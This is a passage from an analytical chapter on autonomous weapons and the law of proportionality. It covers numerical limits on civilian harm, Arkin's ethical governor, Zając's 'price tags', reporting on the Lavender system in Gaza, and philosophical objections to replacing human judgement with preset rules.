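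The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to build the whole judgement into software, with funding from the US Army. They named their program an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. In their simulation, an unmanned aircraft proposed to attack every enemy target it recognised, and the governor worked through these steps:

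1. It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". If the aircraft isn't certain enough what the target is, it holds fire. People set the required certainty before the mission.
2. It checks a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others from the orders for that mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
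3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, the aircraft holds fire.
4. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches for the release position that would do the least harm without breaking a prohibition.
5. It compares that harm with the most that the target's military necessity allows. If the harm is too great, it repeats step 4 with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, there is no attack.

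For step 5, people give the target a necessity level, and the governor looks up the limit in a table:

| Military necessity | Greatest civilian harm permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin's team chose these values only for illustration. In one simulated mission, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor permitted the attack after it calculated a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

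The governor checks its weapons in order of effectiveness and selects the first one within the limit on civilian harm. In the simulation, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had only a 20% chance but endangered civilians within 20 feet. The governor would select the bomb without checking the missile. It may be right to pass over a missile that usually fails, but once the harm counts as "low", the program does not weigh the bomb's better chance of success against the lives in the taxi.

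The governor therefore automates only the estimate of harm, while people assess the military advantage by choosing a necessity level and decide what harm is excessive by filling in the table. The levels are easy to confuse. Arkin's team gave the targets in these missions a necessity of 2, which they called relatively low in one place and moderate in another. At level 1 the governor would have had to spare the taxi, while at level 3 it could have allowed more harm than that to the taxi's occupants.

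### Wright's matrix and Bentham's arithmetic

Wright, whose proposal Zając describes, uses a smaller table. A commander rates both the civilian harm and the military advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, which gives nine combinations. An attack is clearly proportionate if the advantage is substantial and the harm marginal, and clearly disproportionate if those ratings are reversed. When the two ratings match, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises commanders fighting an insurgency to hold back.

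Zając thinks this guidance is better than what the law provides, but objects that it only moves the vagueness from "excessive" to "moderate". Officers can tolerate this vagueness because the table at least makes them state how great they think the advantage is. Software would need an exact boundary between the ratings. If moderate harm begins at five deaths, a strike expected to kill four people and a strike expected to kill five get different ratings, and nothing in Wright's scheme justifies putting the boundary there.

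In 2018 the legal scholar Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, proposed weighing military gain against harm entirely in numbers. The method comes from Jeremy Bentham, who developed utilitarianism in the eighteenth century. Bentham would add up all the pleasure and pain that an action causes to everyone it affects, and approve of the action if there is more pleasure. He measured each pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, by how many people it affects, and by whether it is likely to lead to more of the same or to the opposite. Winter substitutes military gain for pleasure and the harm of an attack for pain.

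To make gain and harm comparable, Winter follows a suggestion from the legal scholars Newton and May and measures the gain in lives saved and injuries prevented. The gain from destroying a tank, for example, is the lives of the friendly soldiers it would otherwise have killed. Winter also wants states to count harm as broadly as they count advantage. Many count the advantage of a whole operation but ignore long-term injuries and damage to civilians' mental health, which makes attacks look better than they are.

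Officers, lawyers and ethicists, not machines, would set the values before deployment, away from the confusion and personal danger of battle. A state could publish its values, and states could agree to give more weight to harm. Winter points out that governments already price lives for other purposes. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $9.6 million.

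Winter treats proportionality as a purely utilitarian principle, which seems wrong. A utilitarian would count the deaths of enemy soldiers as harm, but the legal rule leaves them out. The rule also forbids only excessive harm, and harm may exceed the gain without being excessive. The conversion into lives saved depends on a figure that, as Zając says, commanders can rarely give. A programmer can use Bentham's dimensions as a reminder that both the severity of an injury and the number of people injured matter, but not to work out how many broken legs equal a death. The Department of Transportation's figure won't help her either, because it was meant for deciding how much to spend on protecting the public, and she needs to know how many bystanders an army may kill.

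Winter acknowledges that Bentham did not expect anyone to apply his method with mathematical precision to every judgement, but thinks that computers have now made this possible. Although computers have made the arithmetic faster, the main difficulty was always where the values come from.

### Zając's three solutions

Zając thinks no software short of human intelligence can judge whether harm is excessive. He therefore looks for situations where people can make that judgement beforehand, or where nobody has to make it.

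His most cautious solution is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians to harm. He thinks this would permit attacks on almost all aircraft, on most ships, and on some targets in deserts, polar regions and fortified zones. Commanders could also mark out an area and a period in which they expect no civilians. Weapons limited in this way would still be useful to a military that mainly wants control of the air and sea. The solution fails if people come back to the area unexpectedly, like the families who returned for their belongings.

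In the second solution, a commander sets a limit on civilian harm for one target. Armies already do something similar when a general decides how many civilian deaths a target would justify and a pilot carries out the strike a few hours later. The pilot usually knows too little about the wider plan to reassess the target's value. Zając sees no moral difference if a machine replaces the pilot, estimates the harm on arrival and compares it with the general's limit. He even sees an advantage, because a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may lower the estimate to get under the limit, while software has no such motive. He admits, though, that software may be biased in other ways.

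The commander's judgement has what he calls an "expiry date", which depends on the target. A railway line that supplies the enemy will probably be just as important tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

The third solution is the most ambitious, because no person picks the individual target. Commanders set the greatest number of civilian deaths they would accept for destroying one piece of a given type of equipment, which Zając calls its "price tag". This limit applies to one sector of the front, and commanders revise it every few days. A weapon sent to hunt tanks there compares its estimate of civilian harm with the limit for a tank. Zając argues that destroying a working tank nearly always brings some advantage, because it wears down the enemy's forces. Destroying a particular tank may bring a much greater advantage, for instance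 because it is holding up an offensive. The weapon cannot detect this additional advantage and ignores it, so it would hold fire in some cases where a human would rightly shoot.

The limit on civilian harm can also be too high, as when the enemy is about to surrender or the crew has abandoned the tank. Zając replies that human soldiers make these mistakes too, and that a commander has to allow for them when she sets the limit. Such mistakes could be frequent, because abandoned tanks stand still and nobody hides them, so a weapon may find them more easily than working ones. If a quarter of the tanks it finds are abandoned, the commander should lower the limit by nearly a quarter.

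Zając answers several critics of price tags, including Wagner, who holds that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment. Zając agrees that nobody could do so before the war began, but thinks a commander often can a few hours before the attack. Otherwise, he says, armies could not use artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to arrive. But a shell is in the air for about a minute, so the comparison supports short delays much better than long ones.

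Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając accepts this for an exact figure such as 241, but he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is usually excessive, and that killing one usually isn't. They probably would, but a programmer has to enter a single figure, and their agreement doesn't settle which number between one and 100 she should use. She could choose one, in keeping with Zając's caution. Any higher number would need an argument that he doesn't supply.

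Amoroso fears that price tags would reduce proportionality to counting, and thinks that some civilians, such as children, should weigh more heavily than others. Zając rejects any such ranking because it could lead soldiers to see the remaining civilians as easier to sacrifice. He also disputes the complaint that it is inhuman to let a formula settle such matters, arguing that doctors use formulas to decide who gets treated first in an emergency, and that few people wanted each local physician to choose who received a COVID vaccine. But these medical formulas share out a benefit among people the system is supposed to serve, while a price tag on a tank imposes a risk on people the army does not serve.

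### A strike that passes the limit

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy a rocket launcher and sets the limit at two expected civilian deaths. The launcher is parked beside a workshop. There is an 80% chance that the workshop is empty and a 20% chance that eight civilians are working inside, all of whom the blast would kill. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is below the limit, so the weapon attacks.

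No single strike of this kind kills 1.6 people. Four out of five kill nobody, and the fifth kills eight, which is four times the limit. In 100 such strikes, about 160 civilians would die. The commander may have set the limit because she thought that killing more than two people would be excessive, in which case the weapon has misunderstood her. She could write the rule differently, but each version has its own odd results:

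| Possible deaths | Mean | Rule: mean of two or fewer | Rule: at most a 5% chance of more than two | Rule: more than two must be impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% none, 20% eight | 1.6 | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| 98% none, 2% eighty | 1.6 | Permitted | Permitted | Refused |
| Two for certain | 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The rule in the last column permits a strike that is certain to kill two people, even though it looks the safest. It would also stop almost every attack near a road, because a bus could always come past. A commander who wanted to use the weapon there would have to decide how unlikely an event must be before the weapon may ignore it.

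The result also depends on the estimate of how often the workshop is occupied. If people are inside one night in three, the mean is about 2.7 and the weapon should not have fired. An error of that size would be easy to make with a few days of observation.

All of these rules also treat the uncertainty as fixed. Suppose the weapon, or a drone beside it, could look through the workshop window first and attack only if the workshop was empty. Expected deaths would fall from 1.6 to zero, and the army would lose one attack in five. The duty to take precautions would require such a look if it was feasible. A weapon that only compares a mean with a limit would attack without looking, because 1.6 is already within the limit.

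Now suppose the launcher was about to fire on the commander's troops when she set the limit. Half an hour after the weapon is launched, the launcher fires the enemy's last rocket. The expected harm is still 1.6 deaths, which is within the limit, so the weapon attacks, even though destroying an empty launcher may justify little or no civilian harm. If the data link were working, the commander would have to cancel the attack or lower the limit.

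Without a link, she has to allow for the change beforehand. If the launcher has a one-in-ten chance each hour of losing its importance, there is a 47% chance that it will have done so within six hours. She might therefore keep the mission to an hour. She could also program the limit on civilian harm to fall to zero if the weapon's sensors detect that the rockets are gone. Zając quotes a similar proposal by Homayounnejad, under which a target's value would change automatically with the number of other targets already destroyed. Such rules work for changes that somebody anticipated, but if the two sides agree on a local truce while the weapon is in the air, the limit will still be two.

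### The limits reported from Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’*, for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used numerical limits in Gaza. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used artificial intelligence to generate targets. According to them, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected members. Other software notified the army when a marked person came home.

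People authorised the strikes, so these were not attacks by autonomous weapons. But the limits on civilian deaths resembled Zając's price tags, except that they were set by a person's rank rather than a type of equipment. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative whom Lavender marked. Before the war it had permitted none for people of such low rank. On several occasions, it authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill one battalion or brigade commander.

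One officer said they normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. The army had earlier examined a sample of several hundred marked people and found that Lavender had correctly identified about 90% of them. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it belonged to neither group. The allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths would have applied to strikes on them too, although killing them would have brought no military advantage.

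The army denied to +972 that it had a kill list. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, the army also "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says that its rules require analysts to examine each identification independently. It had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, because a system that only collects data about people is a kind of specialised search engine, and what matters is whether an analyst properly checks a target after the machine's initial search.

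Later reporting supports the figure of 20. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, describes an order that Israel's military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. It allowed mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham treats the investigation as confirmation of his own report. It confirms the number, but the order applied to a wide range of military targets, whether or not Lavender had marked them. The Forward reports that the army told the Times it had changed its rules of engagement but had kept to the law.

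The loosening of the limits is therefore well established, and the army doesn't deny changing its rules. The evidence for the 20 seconds is weaker, since it comes from one officer's description of their own practice. The officer's account doesn't necessarily conflict with the army's statement about its rules, because officers under pressure may skip a required check.

It is less clear how well the army could tell whether a strike was within its limit. Abraham's sources said that software often miscounted the civilians in a house, and a Reuters summary of the New York Times investigation, carried by Nukta, mentions a "crude statistical model" for assessing the risk to civilians. The investigation also used figures from Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, which refers to 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. These figures show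 that strikes with many deaths were common, but not how many deaths officers had expected or which targets came from Lavender.

### When a limit becomes a licence

A fixed limit should make an army more consistent. Without one, two officers may reach opposite decisions about similar houses, perhaps because one has just lost a friend. Zając cites evidence that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of attacks they favour and to value their own troops above foreign civilians. One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer, made a similar case for Lavender. He said that he and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier bereaved two days earlier.

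This is a good argument for keeping grief out of individual decisions, but grief and fear can also affect the limits. Winter hoped that people would set these calmly before a war. According to Kingsley, the Israeli leadership raised its limit on the day of the attack, when it feared another one. Abraham's senior officer also said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets, and that on days with too few, the unit lowered the rating at which a person became a target. The software applied without emotion a threshold that people had chosen under great pressure. If a state published its limits beforehand, as Winter suggests, such changes would at least be visible.

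A limit can also hide a contradiction that somebody weighing a single strike would notice. One of the officers said that the army dropped unguided bombs on junior operatives because it did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people. Yet under the allowance, killing one of these men could be worth the lives of 15 or 20 civilians. The officers also said that the army bombed these men at home because they were easier to find there. If the limit had been zero, the army would have had to look for them elsewhere or let them go.

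Limiting the civilian deaths permitted for each target also doesn't limit the total. Twenty civilian deaths for each of 37,000 targets would be 740,000, almost a third of Gaza's population. The actual toll was far lower, so something other than this limit must have kept it down. An army can add a limit on the total, and Israel's had one. Dawn, citing Reuters, says that the army removed its limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day. Ynetnews reports that the limit was 500 and that army sources described it as a precaution to restrict the number of strikes. Schmitt, who with Thurnher defends autonomous weapons, warned that mid-level officers might have read the limit as a quota of permissible deaths.

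Schmitt's warning is about people who misread a limit. An officer who understands it correctly will still refuse to kill five civilians for a trivial target when the limit is 20, because the law forbids excessive harm whatever the army's orders permit. In Zając's second and third solutions, nobody is left to refuse, and the weapon makes every attack that falls below its limit. The limit must therefore be acceptable even for the least important target the weapon might attack, at the least important moment of its mission.

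Zając's price tags could meet this condition if commanders kept them low, and he accepts that the weapons would then miss some valuable targets. The rocket launcher matters least after it has fired its last rocket, when a limit of zero civilian harm might be right. But the same limit would also have applied half an hour earlier, making the weapon hold fire while the launcher prepared to fire on the commander's troops. A person watching could have approved the attack during those preparations and refused it after the last rocket.

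## Whether rules written beforehand can replace judgement

A better weapon might have detected that the launcher had fired its last rocket. Better sensors or more careful programming would likewise make much of what can go wrong with a firing threshold or a limit on civilian harm rarer. But some philosophers and lawyers object to preset rules even when they work well. They hold that someone must judge the circumstances at the time of an attack (premise 4 of the argument against removing the human final decision), and that a rule can't replace this judgement even if it picks the same targets a good officer would.

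People who think rules written beforehand cannot replace judgement give four main reasons, which concern the nature of moral judgement, the duties of officials, a soldier's freedom not to shoot, and the dignity of the person attacked. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Whether morality can be written down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections. One rests on the claim that nobody can codify moral judgement, meaning that no set of rules, however long, would lead a person without moral sense to the right answer in every case. It runs as follows:

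1. A machine can make moral decisions only by applying rules that its designers gave it.
2. No set of rules captures good moral judgement.
3. So a machine will make moral mistakes that a person of good judgement would avoid.

The philosophers most committed to premise 2 are particularists, who think that the same fact can count against an action in one case and in favour of it in another. If a man is carrying a child, that is normally a reason not to shoot him, but if he has snatched the child and is about to throw her off a bridge, it is part of the reason to shoot. A programmer could add an exception for kidnappers, but that exception would need its own exceptions.

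Premise 2 doesn't depend on particularism, since philosophers who favor rules also accept something close to that premise. John Stuart Mill wrote that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks that acts are right if the best set of rules allows them, says that seeing whether a rule applies can take imagination and interpretation.

This objection concerns how a weapon responds to facts it has detected correctly. The more common objection, discussed by Wood (2025), is that machines miss the subtle cues that separate lawful targets from unlawful ones. A weapon that misidentifies a crutch as a rifle has made a factual mistake. Suppose instead that it correctly detects a man waving his shirt on a stick, but attacks because its list of surrender signs contains only raised hands and white flags. Its rules gave no weight to the waved shirt,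 which was the most important fact in the scene.

One reply is that soldiers follow rules too. Armies drill recruits and give them rules of engagement, partly because they don't want frightened nineteen-year-olds working out the ethics of killing for themselves. But a soldier with the same list of surrender signs would probably recognise the shirt as a sign of surrender. Following a rule well takes some of the judgement that, according to premise 2, the rule lacks. The reply is stronger as an objection to the conclusion, where the machine is compared with a person of good judgement, because an army has to choose between the machine and the soldiers it actually has.

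Premise 1 has held up less well. A system that learns from examples does not need written rules, and large language models can now discuss moral dilemmas that no programmer foresaw. Such a system still contains a rule in the broad sense that every weapon does, but the claim about codification is only that people cannot write down a rule that a novice could apply. That does not rule out a physical process arriving at the right answers, as human brains sometimes do.

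Learning brings back the problem of the canvas covers, because engineers may not know what the system has learned. Moral lessons are also harder to test than factual ones. Engineers can find out whether a truck in a picture was military, but to test whether it was right to spare the driver, they would first have to agree on the answer. Even then, their agreement might not extend to cases unlike those in the test. These difficulties are serious, but they concern what engineers can build and check, so this objection depends largely on the state of technology.

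### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues think something would still be wrong even if engineers overcame all this and a weapon attacked exactly the people a good soldier would have attacked. They hold that killing in war is fully right only if the killer acts for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all. They draw on an old idea in the ethics of war, which they trace to Augustine, that a just fighter must have a right intention.

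Purves and colleagues ask us to imagine a sociopath who joins the army, obeys every order and kills only lawful targets, but is unmoved by the moral reasons for and against killing. They also imagine a racist who kills only lawful targets, but does so out of hatred. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even with a guarantee that he would break no rules. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. On the accounts they draw on, acting for a reason requires taking a fact to count in favour of the act, and software has no such attitude towards anything. They grant that armies will always recruit a few sociopaths by accident, but distinguish this from a policy of sending large numbers of them to war.

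The comparison makes the machine look somewhat worse than it should. Part of our unease about the sociopath may come from doubt that he will keep to the rules when nobody is watching, even if the example stipulates that he will. He is also a person who ought to care about the people he kills and doesn't, a fault that a munition can't have any more than a rifle can.

Purves and colleagues would answer that a rifle doesn't choose anyone. In their discussion of landmines, a smart mine that could recognise fighters would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, so their objection applies to it but not to an ordinary mine. They accept that the smart mine might still be better overall because it would spare civilians. It is still odd that a mine would gain a moral fault by getting better at telling fighters from civilians.

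Someone who accepts Robillard's dilemma can avoid this result by denying that the mine chooses. The reasons that count are then those of the officer who laid it, and they may be excellent. But she has no reason for killing the man who later steps on it, because she doesn't know that he exists. The objection is more convincing as a complaint about what people didn't consider than as one about a machine's state of mind.

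### Discretion tied to a rule

Lawyers call a related fault in officials "fettering discretion". Suppose a law allows a council to give flats to people "in urgent need", and a housing officer decides never to house anyone with more than £10,000 in savings. A woman with £12,000 applies after leaving a violent husband who controls the account. The officer rejects her because of the figure, without reading her letter. The law gave him the power to judge each case, but he applied a fixed limit instead. A court could cancel his decision even if the limit is sensible for most applicants.

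Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, apply this idea to autonomous weapons. Their argument has three premises:

1. An army that uses force against individuals exercises public power over them.
2. Those who exercise public power must consider each case, and must not bind their discretion beforehand.
3. An autonomous weapon follows predetermined algorithms and cannot consider whether the case in front of it calls for an exception.

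*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich 2016), a paper for a CCW meeting, gives two reasons why officials must exercise discretion. Considering someone's case shows them respect, and decisions are better in the long run if officials can adjust to what they failed to foresee. On this argument, an autonomous weapon uses force arbitrarily, even when it happens to attack the right person. Lieblich also finds traces of the duty in the law of war. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which he reads as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing.

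One of the court cases he cites is less strict about rules than premise 2 suggests. A British ministry could give grants towards new equipment, but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. The company British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and received no grant. In 1970 the House of Lords let the ministry keep its rule, as long as officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A preset rule is therefore acceptable if someone could make an exception to it. The people near a target can't present new information to the army, but someone watching could notice it on their behalf. When a munition has no data link, nobody can do this for them.

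#### Whether an army resembles a housing office

For most of history, premise 1 would have seemed absurd. Lieblich points out that the Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in the American Civil War, treated the enemy's citizens as part of the enemy and expected them to suffer the hardships of war. He replies that most modern wars set a powerful state against armed groups in places where no government can protect the civilians. He argues that because the attacker decides these civilians' fate and is often the only party able to protect them, it takes on some of a government's duties towards them.

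He also appeals to consistency. A 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. He doubts that states that protect their own people from such decisions about loans may let software decide whether foreigners live.

The comparison with government works well for an occupied town or a drone campaign over a country without air defences, but badly for Ukraine, where two states with large armies are fighting and neither governs the other's soldiers. Lieblich tries to extend his argument to enemy soldiers. He argues that if soldiers are legitimate targets because we presume they are dangerous, somebody must be able to recognise the one who isn't, such as a man too badly wounded to fight. But lawyers have traditionally held that soldiers are legitimate targets because of their status, however little danger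 they pose at the time. His premise is therefore stronger for civilians than for soldiers, and it gives no reason to object to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because its targets are not people.

#### Whether the commander's judgement is enough

Schmitt and Thurnher would say that the commander exercised discretion when she launched the weapon. Lieblich replies that if she couldn't predict what the weapon would do, she didn't exercise discretion over it, and if she could predict exactly what it would do, the weapon is too simple to meet the law's standards.

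The second half of the dilemma is wrong, or at least much too general. The law applies to the attack, and a simple device can carry out a lawful attack in a simple place. If a commander knows that a torpedo will attack any large ship in a stretch of sea, and that the only ships there for the next 20 minutes will be enemy destroyers, she has considered the case about as fully as anyone could.

Lieblich comes close to accepting this when he discusses older weapons. He sees no problem with the fact that nobody can recall a bullet or a shell, because circumstances rarely change before it lands. He says that landmines do bind discretion, and that this may be what is wrong with them. He adds that a commander knows a mine's limits and will restrict its use, but may be tempted to leave the judgement to a more sophisticated weapon. If a shell differs from a mine in the length of the delay before it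 takes effect, bound discretion is a matter of degree, and the six-hour hunt for trucks is closer to the mine.

A designer might try to keep the long mission and program the weapon to hold fire whenever a situation is complex. Lieblich objects that recognising complexity takes judgement. The farmer's truck was an easy case by the munition's measurements, so the rule would not have applied.

Lieblich limits premise 3 to machines that lack metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking. A housing officer uses metacognition when he notices that his savings rule is giving a silly answer. Software can already compare a rule with a case and produce an argument for an exception, although people disagree about whether this is thinking. If machines became reliably capable of metacognition, premise 3 would fail. Another objection might remain, because administrative law also limits an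 official's power to delegate a decision. The woman with £12,000 could still complain if the council had let a contractor's program decide, however well the program handled her letter.

### The soldier in the river

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, grant that autonomous weapons may obey the law of war better than soldiers do, but they worry about that obedience. The law permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier with an enemy in her sights can always decide not to fire. A weapon that attacks whatever its rule allows removes that choice. Shany and Shereshevsky think we should keep it, because it lets soldiers remain more than instruments of war and lets the people they aim at hope to be spared.

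Suppose a sniper watches an enemy soldier leave his rifle and uniform on a river bank and wade in to wash. He hasn't surrendered and isn't wounded, so the law allows her to kill him, but she lowers her rifle.

The philosopher Michael Walzer collected real stories of this kind. In one, George Orwell, fighting in Spain, chose not to shoot a half-dressed man who was running along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell wrote that a man in that state "isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature. Walzer stresses that killing such men breaks no rule, but he thinks refusing to kill them is central to why war has rules.

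Other critics have drawn on the same stories to argue that soldiers feel compassion and machines don't. But soldiers also feel hatred and fear, and Heller (2023) insists on counting the times when a soldier shows no compassion and deliberately kills a civilian. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this objection by relying on choice instead of feeling. Their argument applies whether the sniper pities the man or simply doesn't feel like shooting.

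If an autonomous weapon took the sniper's place, no one would consider letting the bather live. If its target profile requires a uniform, the weapon will ignore him because he is undressed, and he will survive as a false negative. If a drone has tracked him from his camp to the river, his score may still be 0.99, and the weapon will attack.

#### How free the sniper is

International law may not oblige the sniper to shoot, but her own army can, and soldiers who disobey a lawful order may go to prison. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that soldiers act under heavy pressure, but argue that the formal ability to refuse is enough. They point out that we also consider soldiers free enough to be guilty of war crimes.

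A soldier's refusal to shoot may not save anyone, either. One of Walzer's stories comes from the poet Robert Graves, who was looking through a telescopic sight during the First World War when he saw a German taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

A defender of autonomous weapons could add that commanders are also free to refrain. A commander can leave the river out of the area she gives the weapon, or decide not to launch it. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that these weapons would replace selective attacks with the use of all permissible force against every legitimate target. Whether that happened would depend on how many weapons an army had and how strictly it set them. An army with few munitions and cautious settings would leave most lawful targets alone. But the stories are about responding to the sight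 of a man washing himself, and a commander cannot do that in advance.

#### Whether restraint could be programmed

An engineer could instruct a weapon to hold fire on anyone who is undressed and unarmed. That would have saved Graves's German, but probably not Orwell's messenger, who was half dressed and on a military errand. Walzer's other examples include men who were smoking or enjoying the sun, and each case would need its own rule. An enemy who learned of the exception for undressed people could send swimmers across a river with explosives. A sniper's mercy is harder to exploit because nobody can count on it.

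A system could learn restraint from records of soldiers who held their fire, but Shany and Shereshevsky warn that a machine made to imitate soldiers might also learn their vengefulness. They see few signs that states plan to build such restraint. They concede that it would weaken their argument if it worked, but they are less sure that it would weaken the part about human choice, because the restraint itself would follow a script.

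An easier way to restore uncertainty would be to have the weapon spare one lawful target in 20 at random. The man in the river could then hope to be lucky. If all that mattered was that his fate was uncertain, and a whim was as good as a reason, the lottery would be nearly as good as the sniper. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that a person's ability to look at him and decide matters more than the uncertainty itself.

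Programmed restraint might still be a kind of mercy. A government that declares an amnesty for deserters shows leniency to people it has never met, whereas a president who pardons one deserter after reading his mother's letter responds to that man. An army that programmed its weapons to spare bathers would be granting something like an amnesty, and the officers who insisted on it would deserve credit. The man in the river would survive, as he would if a sniper had pitied him, and he could rely on the rule more than on her mood. But he would not have been pardoned, because nobody would have seen him. If restraint could be programmed well, the argument from the freedom to refrain would therefore be about the lack of a person who sees him and responds, and no longer about lives that mercy would have saved.

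### Human dignity

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gives an early version of the objection people usually mean when they call these weapons inhuman. He argues that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement, and that nobody can delegate justice to an automated process. Human Rights Watch adds that machines cannot understand or respect the value of the lives they take, and that they reduce people to data points. The objection is that killing a person is compatible with his dignity only if whoever decides to kill him can understand what a life is, and that machines lack this understanding.

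In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, separates the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?". Even if machines could aim better than people and save many lives, he would forbid them to attack people without meaningful human control. He argues that the target of such a weapon becomes an object to destroy and has no way to appeal to an enemy's humanity, however futile that appeal might be.

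The UN Human Rights Committee, to which Heyns then belonged, was more cautious in its 2019 comment on the right to life. It said that weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions, but not that they violate this right. It added that states should not put them into operation unless they have established that their use respects the right.

The obvious reply is that a bomb doesn't understand what a life is either, and that people in a barracks can't appeal to the humanity of a pilot at 15,000 feet. Sharkey (2018), who is sympathetic to the critics, concludes that other weapons also compromise dignity and that the concept is ambiguous, so opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on it alone.

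Heyns's side can answer that a bomb only carries out the decision of the pilot, who knew what a life was and chose the barracks, while an autonomous weapon replaces that decision. This answer has some force, but it abandons the objection that the machine understands nothing, which is equally true of the bomb, and returns to the earlier one that no person decided about this target. That objection won't persuade anyone who thinks the programmers and the commander did decide.

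The harder reply is that refusing autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that over a year of fighting in one district, soldiers would unlawfully kill 50 civilians and autonomous weapons would kill ten. Heyns calls human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low" and says that the gains from improving it would be significant. He would still refuse the weapons, and 40 more people would die. A villager who didn't know whether she would be one of the 40 would probably choose the autonomous weapons.

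Heyns could compare his position to the ban on torture, which most of us would keep even if torture sometimes saved lives. But torture does something terrible to a victim who would otherwise be spared it. An enemy soldier whom either a sniper or a machine may lawfully kill loses his life in both cases, and the only difference is any indignity the machine adds. That indignity may be real, but it is hard to believe that it outweighs 40 deaths.

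Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, defends the narrower claim that leaving important reasoning about values to machines damages dignity, so people must decide whenever humanity and military necessity conflict. He does not require a human decision in close combat, where soldiers act largely by instinct. This would also exempt the warship's gun and most other defences against fast attacks. To apply his rule to a longer mission, though, someone has to know beforehand which attacks will raise a conflict of values, and the commander who sent the munition after trucks thought that none would.

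### If machines obeyed the law better than soldiers

The figures of 50 and ten also affect the other arguments differently. The claim that morality resists codification would be much weaker, because it predicts moral mistakes and these would have become rare. Rare mistakes that no sane person would make would still be a worry, since every copy of the weapon might repeat them. Lieblich's point about the quality of decisions would also weaken once the weapon had a long record in varied conditions. His point about respect would not weaken, because the housing officer wrongs the woman by ignoring her letter even if a flat was never available.

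The argument from right reasons holds as long as machines have no attitudes towards what they do, and the freedom to refrain was meant for exactly this situation. But neither amounts to a prohibition. Purves and colleagues say that their objection could be outweighed if machines were significantly better than soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky largely agree, and would require the state to show, in the legal review that should precede a new weapon, that the improvement makes up for what is lost.

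The burden seems easy to meet if there would be ten deaths instead of 50, but probably not if there would be 48, and the evidence would rarely be good enough to show so small a difference. None of these writers says how many lives must be saved to meet it, so a government that accepted their arguments would have to choose a number, much as Zając's commander has to choose how many civilians a tank is worth.

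The arguments also differ in what they require of a human who does have the final say. Shany and Shereshevsky require only that the person could refuse. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target and checks only that it is a man meets that condition, though they might object to the practice on other grounds. On Lieblich's view, the officer has hardly exercised discretion, because he has treated the people on his screen much as the housing officer treated the woman with £12,000.

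## What a human final say achieves in practice

An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds has the final say over it, but most arguments for human judgement depend on the officer also noticing what a rule would miss and acting on it. Psychologists have tested how people behave in roughly this position, and military inquiries have examined cases in which human approval failed to stop a mistake.

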